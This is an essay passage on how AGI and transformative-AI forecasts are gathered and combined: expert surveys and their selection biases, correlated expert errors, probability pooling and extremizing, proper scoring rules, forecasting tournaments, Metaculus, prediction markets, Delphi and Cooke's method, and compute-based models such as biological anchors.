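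The researchers then used a regression to compare attendees, holding job, region and gender constant. If they used natural logarithms, HLAI attendees put the even-chance date for this system less than half as many years away as comparable people at the other two conferences did. Region, job and gender had weaker and less consistent effects.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because they left fewer years between their 10% and 90% dates. However, halving the time until each date also halves the gap between the dates. For the 99% system, HLAI attendees' gap and their time until the 50% date were both shorter than other respondents' by almost exactly the same proportion, so relative to that time they were about as uncertain as everyone else.

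The choice of venue isn't always so important. When AI Impacts expanded its survey from two AI publication venues to six, researchers who had published at the four new ones gave similar answers to the rest. Conferences on human-level AI differ from general conferences because people who think human-level AI is far away have less reason to attend. Even in the 2018 survey, respondents' conference, job, region and gender together explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in the dates, depending on the scenario, so two people at the same conference could still give very different dates.

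### A survey of AI safety leaders

People concerned about catastrophic risks from AI are another group with a reason to expect transformative AI soon. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the answers of 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security and agreed to publication. In February 2026 the organisers asked them when there would be an even chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045.

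If the 59 were a random sample of some larger group, that group's median would probably be within about a year of 2033. But commenters under the post objected to how the 59 were selected. One argued that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to see AI safety as pressing, so few of them become leaders in the field. Another concluded that the summit survey understates how much opinions vary. By his reading of a graph from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the middle half of researchers' dates for a 50% chance of full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120, a spread of more than 75 years, compared with five at the summit.

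Some of the difference must come from the definitions. The summit's question left out the last 10% of jobs, which could be the ones people disagree about most. The commenter also cited individual forecasters whose distributions for superintelligence spanned well over a century. Another participant correctly replied that one person's uncertainty is not the same as disagreement between people.

The objection is still good without that example. The organisers describe the group as self-selected and say it probably leans towards people who take existential risk seriously. Their survey is a reasonable guide to what people at the summit thought, but a reader who took it as a guide to what AI experts think would get a date that is probably too early and, more seriously, the impression that experts nearly agree.

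Self-selection can be much stronger among people who turn up to a public event. At Harvard University, researchers asked an audience how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, using a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band before the event, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The researchers who surveyed the audience think self-selection is one likely reason for the gap, along with changes to the wording and answer format and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

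Recruiters often rely on volunteers and on experts' own contacts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The researchers found their 272 experts through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form and professional networks, and required relevant experience or publications. Of those who joined, 79% completed all three rounds. This figure is not comparable to AI Impacts' 10% response rate, which is the share of invited people who took part.

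Some organisers recruit prominent experts instead of trying to represent a profession. Murphy and colleagues explain that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel recruits those whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Such a panel can show what advice a government is likely to hear, which random sampling would be a poor way to find out.

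### Errors that experts share

Even if the experts were chosen at random and all of them replied, they could all be wrong in the same direction, because they read the same papers, watch the same product launches and learn from the same history of economic growth. The question format can also introduce a shared error. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, changing the format moved the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 17 years. If everyone had received the same format, averaging more answers would not have removed any error it caused.

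In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much a group's information is worth when its members make related errors. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, such as the year AGI arrives. Each expert's errors average zero over many such estimates, and the variance of the errors, σ², is the same for every expert. The correlation between two experts' errors, ρ, is the same for every pair. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake.

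To get the variance of the average estimate, one adds up the *n* individual variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances between different experts, each equal to ρσ², then divides by *n*²:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*.

If *m* experts made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

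*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the errors of 45 experts have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the panel carries about as much information as three independent experts (45 ÷ 14.2, or about 3.2).

| Number of experts | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 | If ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 45 | 8.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,580 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

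The effective number of experts never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however many join. Each expert's error can be split into a part that everybody shares and a part that is personal, and averaging cancels out the personal parts but not the shared one. If a typical expert's error is about 20 years, the average of 45 independent experts would typically be wrong by about 3 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically be wrong by about 11 years, and adding a million more experts of the same kind would barely reduce that.

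Adding an expert who makes different mistakes helps much more than adding a similar one. A 46th expert similar to the rest would raise the effective number from 3.169 to 3.172. If the newcomer's errors were independent of the others' and just as large, the effective number could rise to almost 4.2, with about a quarter of the total weight on the newcomer. With an equal weight of one in 46, it would rise only to 3.3. So an organiser who adds one economist to a panel of AI researchers and averages all the answers equally loses most of the benefit of including the economist.

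The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation of experts' errors about AGI until AGI arrives. Researchers could estimate a correlation from short-range AI questions that have already been settled, but experts' errors about next year's benchmark scores may be less correlated than their errors about 2050. Agreement among the experts doesn't measure the correlation either, since they may agree because they share a mistake or because the answer is obvious.

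The assumption that errors average zero is also optimistic. If the whole profession consistently puts the date ten years too late, and nobody knows to correct for it, that error is in addition to what the formula covers. The formula also applies to estimates of a quantity, such as a date. It is a useful analogy for probabilities but doesn't give an exact count.

### Three ways to pool five probabilities

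Suppose five experts give transformative AI a 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80% chance of arriving by some date. The mean is about 27%, and the median is 10%.

A third method works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five experts' odds are about 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.667 and 4. To find their geometric mean, one multiplies them together and takes the fifth root, which gives 0.20. Converting the pooled odds *o* back into a probability,

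*o* ÷ (1 + *o*) = 0.20 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 17%.

The methods also respond differently when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Method | Original answers | If the 2% becomes 0.01% | If the 80% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17% | 6% | 28% |

The mean suits someone who thinks one of the experts has the right view of AI but has no idea which. Picking an expert at random and adopting her probability would, on average, give the event a 27% chance. If every expert divides 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress, the three means will also total 100%, but the medians may not. For example, three experts who answer 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70 have medians of 20%, 20% and 10%, which total only 50%.

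The mean, however, barely changes whether an expert answers one in fifty or one in ten thousand, though those answers can reflect very different beliefs. It also tends to be too far from 0% and 100%. In 2010, the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that if several forecasters are each well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time) but give different probabilities, a weighted mean of their forecasts is not calibrated and lacks sharpness.

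The median is the safest choice when some answers may be mistakes, jokes or attempts to influence the result. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, very late answers pulled the mean even-chance year to 2081, 41 years after the median. But the median discards a lot of information. In the five-expert example, the two highest answers could fall from 40% and 80% to 11% and 12% without changing the median.

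A median is only robust if the analyst keeps the extreme answers. Müller and Bostrom let people tick "never" but left those answers out of the averages. When asked for the year by which there would be a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never". Counting those answers as later than any date would have pushed the median past the published 2075. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise set aside answers of more than 5,000 years, which they took to mean "never". Fifteen of the 164 people who completed their survey gave at least one such answer.

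The geometric mean of odds makes sense when each expert has been weighing evidence that multiplies the odds. Suppose everyone agrees that a new result doubles the odds of transformative AI. The pooled odds rise from 0.20 to 0.40, or about 29%, whether the experts update their own forecasts before pooling or someone updates the pooled forecast afterwards. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean, which rises to about 36% if the experts update first, but to 43% if someone doubles the odds of the original mean.

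The geometric mean's main weakness is its sensitivity to extreme confidence. In the example, one expert who switches from 2% to 0.01% cuts the pooled probability by more than half, and one who answers 0% reduces it to zero. In the 2018 conference survey, 41 of 157 experts gave a 0% or 100% chance to at least one milestone that could plausibly have been reached within three years. Anyone pooling their odds would have to drop these experts or replace their answers with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%, and the choice of values could largely determine the result.

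For a panel on transformative AI, the mean is probably the best default for planning, because it reflects a minority's warning and gives probabilities that add up correctly. The median is better for describing a typical panelist. The geometric mean would be most attractive for experienced forecasters who choose carefully between 1% and 0.1%, but many AI experts have had little practice with such small probabilities.

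### Making a pooled forecast more extreme

Some forecasters move a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the 17% in the example falls to about 8%.

Extremizing can help when the experts have different evidence. Suppose two people would both start at 50% for some event. Each then learns an independent fact that makes the event four times as likely to happen as not, so both say 80%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and say 94%. Every averaging method gives 80%, which is too low because it uses only one fact's worth of evidence. If both people had learned the same fact, 80% would be right, and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

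Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found that extremizing improved pooled forecasts in the geopolitical tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They had many questions with known outcomes, so they could learn how large an adjustment worked. Transformative AI has no such record, and experts on it draw on much of the same public evidence.

Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction, because the usual method treats 50% as the neutral starting point. Suppose two experts both start from a 1% chance of explosive economic growth, and separate pieces of evidence raise each of them to 20%. Each piece has multiplied the odds by almost 25, so someone with both should say about 86%. The usual adjustment would instead push the combined forecast below 20%, because 20% is less than 50%. Since people disagree about the right starting probability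 for transformative AI, an organiser should publish the unadjusted figure and leave extremizing to readers who can justify it.

### Why the spread belongs next to the pooled figure

A panel of five experts who all say 27% has nearly the same mean as a panel whose members say 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 80%, but a government might treat the two very differently. The first panel gives it a fairly clear estimate, though the experts may share an error. In the second, the experts at 2% and 80% probably disagree about something specific, and finding out what it is could be more useful than acting on the average.

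For a panel of 45, the simplest way to show the spread of answers is to plot every one. A large survey can give the median with the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A confidence band around the average isn't a substitute for either. It also helps to state the pooling method, since the same answers in the example gave combined figures from 10% to 27% depending on which of the three methods was used.

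### What a small panel can add

A panel of 45 experts can't represent thousands, so its answers don't support a claim about "46% of economists", but its size is a much weaker objection to using it for forecasting. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 45 experts to 1,580 raises the effective number of independent experts from 3.2 to 3.3. The money for the extra 1,535 replies would be better spent on finding people who think differently, or on paying the existing panelists to think for longer.

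Organisers of small panels can also ask people to explain their answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey at a 2009 AGI conference in which 18 of the 21 participants answered follow-up questions by email. Comments can show how people understood the question, which a median cannot. At the 2026 summit, where the median answer was 2033, one respondent said that a question about computer jobs alone would have made the dates one to three years earlier, because robots would be the limiting factor.

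If panelists answer under their own names, as the Clark Center's do, readers can look up their expertise and financial interests and later check who was right. One commenter on the summit survey gave little weight to anonymous AI safety experts. Some people may avoid putting their name to an opinion that would embarrass them in front of colleagues, but when answers are named, readers can consider each one separately and decide which deserve more attention.

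A small panel is also good at detecting changes of mind. If six of 45 panelists move from "uncertain" to "agree" between two polls and nobody moves the other way, the share agreeing rises by 13 points. In two separate random samples of 45, a rise of that size could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points. But when the same people answer twice, we can see that all six switches went the same way, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each switch were equally likely to go in either direction. The panelists may have switched because of the same news story, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Their comments are the best place to find out.

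## Tournaments, forecasting platforms and markets

When six panelists switch from "uncertain" to "agree", readers can see which way opinion is moving but not whether it is becoming more accurate. Testing accuracy requires collecting probabilities for an event that will either clearly occur or clearly not occur, then scoring them once the outcome is known.

An organiser could replace the Clark Center's statement about growth with "US real GDP will be at least 4% higher in 2030 than in 2029, according to the first official estimate". Statisticians will publish that estimate early in 2031, which will settle the question. If a forecaster gives it a 5% chance in 2026 and a 12% chance in 2028, the dated record shows when she changed her mind and by how much, so she can't claim later that she expected such growth all along.

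A university team called the Good Judgment Project won the best-known test of this approach, a series of US intelligence tournaments that began in 2011. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best methods of combining forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts, and outperformed the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Accurate forecasters also tend to stay accurate (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*), so past scores, which votes on an agreement scale do not provide, help identify the people worth listening to.

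### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The usual grade is the Brier score. With *p* for the stated probability, and *y* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If she believes 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% instead to look decisive, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Saying 50% also gives her 0.25, whether or not the event happens.

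In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Her report doesn't affect the first part. The second part is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when she reports what she believes. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A simpler rule that scored people by the absolute difference between *p* and *y* would not be proper. Someone who believes the probability is 30% would expect a score of 0.42 if she reported 30% and only 0.30 if she reported 0%. Since lower scores are better, she would have an incentive to call the event impossible.

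(Some researchers add up the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every figure. That is why Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give 0.5 rather than 0.25 as the score for knowing nothing.)

The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to report very small probabilities accurately. Reporting 0.01% when you believe 1% adds about one four-hundredth as much to your penalty, on average, as reporting 10% when you believe 30%. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, it adds about a quarter as much. The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters by −ln(the probability they gave to what actually happened), so giving zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty.

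An analyst can grade an agreement answer in this way only after deciding what probability it stands for, and that choice can determine which forecaster scores better. An economist might agree with ten statements about the future, six of which come true, while a colleague answers "uncertain" to all ten. If "uncertain" means 50%, the colleague's average score is 0.25, where lower is better. The economist scores slightly better, at 0.24, if "agree" means 60%, but much worse, at 0.33, if it means 90%.

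### Questions that nobody can mark for decades

A proper score is much less useful when the question is whether AGI will arrive by 2070. Forecasters can't learn from the answer in time to improve, and a prize in 2071 gives them little incentive to work hard now. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect accuracy to decline as forecasts look further ahead, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people make stronger, more theory-driven forecasts when feedback is slow.

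Even knowing whether AGI arrived by 2070 would be weak evidence about who forecast well. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% and the experts' was 25%. If 2070 passes without AGI, the superforecasters' figure will have the better Brier score, 0.017 against 0.063. But an observer who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should then put only about 54% on the superforecasters' figure, because it implies an 87% chance of no AGI and the experts' figure implies 75%. AGI's first arrival is a single event, and it would take many such questions to tell which group forecasts better.

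One way round the delay is to ask about earlier events that ought to change the long-range forecast. In a made-up example from Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, the chance that annual world growth exceeds 15% by 2045 is 45%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of such growth is therefore 27.5%, and it should jump to 45% on the day an AI system passes the test. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series is useless here because neither answer would change the growth forecast.

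They score each early question by dividing the gap between the average forecasts on its two branches by the typical disagreement among forecasters within a branch. A question therefore scores well if its answer would change forecasts a lot and leave forecasters in close agreement. But the score tests only the first step, and nobody will know until 2045 whether 45% was a sensible forecast for a world with good AI programmers.

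### Grading forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring also gives quick feedback, by grading forecasters on how well they predict another skilled group's forecasts. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe, organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's judgements. Organisers can score the teams within days, even when the event is decades away.

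The method is supposed to reward honesty indirectly. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the question carefully with the same evidence, her best guess of their answer is her own best guess of the truth. The argument fails if the teams collude or both default to an obvious number such as 50%, so the organisers need rules to prevent this. It also fails if she has evidence that the others lack. If she thinks the probability is 40% and expects them to say 10%, she gets the best score by predicting 10%.

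Some evidence supports reciprocal scoring. In earlier experiments, which the 2022 paper summarises, people who predicted each other's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events directly, but those events were near enough in time to check. For long-range questions, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. If two teams both give AGI by 2050 a 5% chance and predict each other's forecasts perfectly, they will get perfect reciprocal scores. If AGI then arrives in 2049, their Brier score will be 0.90, close to the worst possible.

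The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's AGI question will be settled by a later vote of the panel, so forecasters are rewarded for predicting where expert opinion will end up. This ties the forecast more closely to reality than reciprocal scoring does, since a panel that votes in 2045 will have seen the AI of 2045. But forecasters still have to wait until the vote, and the later panelists could also share a mistake, for example by raising their standards every time AI meets the old ones.

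### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these ideas in a tournament held between June and October 2022. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed a commitment of at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and payment of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. A companion post by the Institute and Bridget Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which is probably right, because 88 superforecasters answered a question about AI catastrophe.

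The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they compared reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers could grade near-term forecasts against what happened. For forecasts about years after 2030, they used a form of reciprocal scoring in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who did this well and wrote persuasive explanations could earn bonuses.

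"Advanced AI" meant one system that passed the four-part checklist with the two-hour Turing test and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Years with a 5% and a 95% chance | 2035 and 2120 | 2029 and 2097 | 2029 and 2100 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
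| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Only about 30 superforecasters, 12 to 24 experts and at most nine AI specialists answered these questions. Bostrom was born in 1973, so he probably won't be alive to ask in 2100.

The forecasts for growth were very different. During the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance of passing the 115% growth threshold by 2100, and the median expert gave 19%. Many superforecasters presumably expected something that Bostrom would call AGI but did not expect it to transform the economy. Reporting only their AGI forecast would make them seem to expect transformative AI.

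In their written explanations, teams that expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and to the steady gains from building larger models. Those that expected it later thought these gains might run out, perhaps for lack of training data, and noted that forecasts about AI had a poor record.

Four months of discussion brought the superforecasters' estimates closer to one another but not to the experts'. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of superforecasters' median estimates fell by 38% for the date of advanced AI and by 42% for the Bostrom question. Among AI specialists it rose by 35% and 207%, respectively. Only five specialists answered, so one person's changed estimate could produce an increase as large as the second. For example, if the five had begun with 40%, 43%, 46%, 49% and 52%, the specialist at 40% could have tripled the standard deviation by moving to 16%.

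Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views on the risks themselves. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, since embarrassing feedback on long-range forecasts was so far off. The people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

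Participants blamed the format as well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. A reader there gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those figures are right, the experts who stayed were an unusual group, and their final answers may differ from those the full group would have given.

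Reciprocal scores also depended on who knew whom. Hadshar explains that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with each other's habits rather than skill at predicting the future. People with high scores also gave lower risks. The AI specialists' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, but it was 3% among the five with the best reciprocal scores. Weighting forecasters by these scores would therefore make the combined forecast much less alarming, even though the link between the scores and long-range accuracy is untested.

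The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had answers by mid-2025. These short-range results therefore don't settle which group to believe about 2060.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, each with four conditions that a single system must meet. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the stronger "general AI", it must handle the Turing test, expert questions and programming problems from the tournament's checklist, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

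In February 2026, 80,000 Hours reported a 25% chance of the stronger version by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032 for the stronger version and August 2028 for the weak one.

These questions are most useful for their record of updates. In 2020, the median for the stronger version was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. It was 2040 when the tournament closed in October 2022. It later fell well into the 2030s, but rose by two years in the year to February 2026. A survey conducted every year or two could easily miss that reversal.

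The median forecast for the weak version was 2028 in October 2022 and is 2028 again now, even though AI has improved greatly in between. One possible reason is that the question requires somebody to test a system and announce the result. Companies have little to gain from testing the same model on an old video game and a particular kind of Turing test, so the forecast may partly depend on whether forecasters expect anyone to run these tests.

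80,000 Hours lists the tournament's superforecasters as using Metaculus's definition, but their checklist had no robotics requirement. Hadshar describes the checklist as harder than Metaculus's weak version and easier than its strong one. When the tournament ended, Metaculus users gave 2028 for the weak version and 2040 for the strong one, while the superforecasters gave 2060 for their intermediate target. Definitions can't explain why the superforecasters' date was later than both, so the two groups disagreed, perhaps because Metaculus attracts people with an unusual interest in AI.

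Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms produce earlier dates than surveys because a question with a checkable answer has to name a narrower, easier target than what most people mean by AGI. This explanation fits the weak version of the question well but the strong version less well, because many definitions of AGI would not require the model car task.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract for an election next month costs 60 cents, anyone who thinks the chance is 70% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the probability. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have more reason to think carefully than survey respondents do.

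This works much less well for AGI by the end of 2045. Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 60% and could earn 4% a year on her savings elsewhere. One dollar in nineteen years is worth about 47 cents to her today, so she will pay at most 0.6 × 47 = 28 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives, and at most 0.4 × 47 = 19 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. On most exchanges the two prices add up to $1, so she would only bet against AGI if the first contract cost more than 81 cents. She therefore has no reason to correct any price between 28 and 81 cents.

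An exchange can narrow that range by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Traders can also sell early, but someone who buys in 2026 and plans to sell in 2027 is betting on what other traders will think in 2027. Such bets have the same weakness as reciprocal scoring.

Prices are also easy to move when few people trade. If only $2,000 of offers are priced between 40 and 60 cents, anyone with $2,000 can buy them all and briefly make AGI look much more likely. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a financial stake in AI might do this to influence the public narrative about timelines. In a busy market, other traders would quickly bet against the manipulator and profit, but they have little reason to do so on a question about the distant future.

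Transformative AI creates a stranger problem, because it might change what money is worth to the winner. Let *q* be a trader's probability of transformative AI and *v* the value to her of a dollar in a transformed world, compared with a dollar in an ordinary one. Leaving interest aside, she breaks even at a price of

*qv* ÷ (*qv* + 1 − *q*).

If she thinks the chance is 50% but expects AI to make everybody so rich that a dollar matters half as much, she will pay 33 cents. If she expects AI to take her job, so that a dollar matters twice as much, she will pay 67 cents. If she expects transformative AI to kill everyone, *v* is zero and she won't pay anything, however likely she thinks it is. We can't correct the price without knowing which of these traders set it.

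A company can spend heavily on AI without thinking that AGI is probable, although such spending is sometimes read as a much larger bet on AGI because it puts hundreds of billions of dollars at risk. Sarma and colleagues treat the spending as an implicit forecast but point out that a firm might also spend because it fears a rival getting there first. A company that gives AGI only a 10% chance could also sensibly spend $100 billion on it if success would be worth $2 trillion.

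### Delphi rounds and Cooke's method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a discussion without letting the loudest or most senior person dominate. Experts answer separately and usually anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons, and the experts answer again. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing.

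Experts who see a summary of the group's forecasts may move towards the middle simply because it is the middle. Five experts might start with median years for AGI of 2032, 2038, 2045, 2060 and 2090. If each then moves halfway to 2045, the spread halves and the group looks much more certain, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Organisers can partly guard against this by asking people what changed their minds, since a new argument is a better reason to move than discovering that one is an outlier.

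MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a recent Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave probabilities for how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be by 2030, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. The study did not ask when AGI will arrive. Assuming governments and organisations carry on as they are, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

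These are averages, so a minority could account for much of them. For example, if a fifth of the experts said 42% and the rest said 2%, the mean would be 10%. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Because the risks overlap, the implied chance is lower, but it would be worth asking the experts for it directly. The forecasts would also be hard to grade, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, which people can count, or a collapse of democratic norms, which they would argue about.

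Delphi studies usually count every expert equally. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty accurately. Besides the real questions, each expert answers calibration questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity.

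If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On ten questions, an expert with none, five, four and one of the true values in these four intervals scores about 0.68. An expert with three, two, two and three scores about 0.002, because six of the ten true values fell outside her ranges. The analyst weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. Even if the second expert scored three times as high as the first on narrowness, she would have less than 1% of their combined weight. Experts whose calibration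 score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Choosing the calibration questions is the hard part for transformative AI. An analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores, data-centre spending and productivity growth, but someone who predicts benchmarks very well may understand little about how hospitals adopt technology, and luck can strongly affect scores on only ten questions. Weighting the experts also can't correct an error they all make about 2050 if that error doesn't appear in their answers about 2027. Cooke's method is probably most useful here for identifying experts whose ranges are far too narrow, because that fault seems likely to carry over from short-range questions to long-range ones.

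### How the methods compare with an agreement scale

| Method | Cost | Can someone settle the question? | Incentive | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-scale panel | Low: one tick and an optional comment | Rarely, and grading an answer requires an assumed probability | Reputation, if votes are public | People differ in how they read the statement and when they agree |
| Tournament | High: at least 36 hours and $2,000 to $10,000 per person on the 2022 terms | Yes for near-term events; decades later for the rest | Prizes for accuracy | Fatigue and dropouts; short-range skill may not carry over |
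| Reciprocal scoring | Low, once skilled forecasters are taking part | Within days, by comparing forecasts | Prizes for predicting others | Shared errors score well; unusual evidence goes unrewarded |
| Vote by a future panel | Low now, but someone has to keep a panel going | Yes, when the panel votes | Being right about later expert opinion | Long wait; the panel may share an error or move its standard |
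| Metaculus | Low: volunteers forecast when they like | Yes, if somebody runs the tests | Points and standing on the site | Self-selected users; checklists that miss what people mean by AGI |
| Prediction market | Traders tie up their own money | Yes, under the contract's terms | Profit | Thin trading, locked-up capital and uncertain value of the payout |
| Delphi study | Fairly high: several rounds for every expert | Depends on the wording | Usually none for accuracy | Experts may converge without learning anything |
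| Cooke's method | High: analysts must write and check calibration questions | Yes for the calibration questions | More weight in the result | Good calibration on near-term questions may not extend to AGI |

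## Forecasts calculated from models and trends

A superforecaster who gives AGI a 13% chance by 2070 has probably thought about computer chips, research budgets and how much better AI still has to become, but readers see only the 13%. A modeller estimates each of these separately and calculates an arrival date from the estimates.

Many models of transformative AI rest on one rule: developers can build it once they can afford enough computation to train it. What they can afford is

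effective computation = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose that in some future year a company spends $1 billion on training, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and algorithms are ten times as efficient as today's. The company then has the equivalent of 10²⁸ operations with today's algorithms. If the modeller thinks there is a 15% chance that this is enough for transformative AI, the model gives a 15% chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year. Repeating the calculation for each year produces a probability curve like the ones that surveys collect.

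### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so she based her estimates on biology. If a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has done about 10²⁴ by the age of 32. At the other extreme, all the animal brains in evolutionary history may have done about 10⁴¹.

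Cotra gave about two thirds of the weight to estimates between these extremes, in which engineers train a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain. The amount of training depends on how long the network must work before anyone can judge the result. A guess at the next word in a sentence can be checked immediately, but a research plan might take months to succeed or fail, so learning from each attempt takes far more computation.

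She extended trends to estimate the other inputs. Roughly, a dollar would buy twice as much computation every two and a half years, better algorithms would halve the amount needed about as often, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of US output. While all three trends last, effective computation grows about 8,000-fold in a decade.

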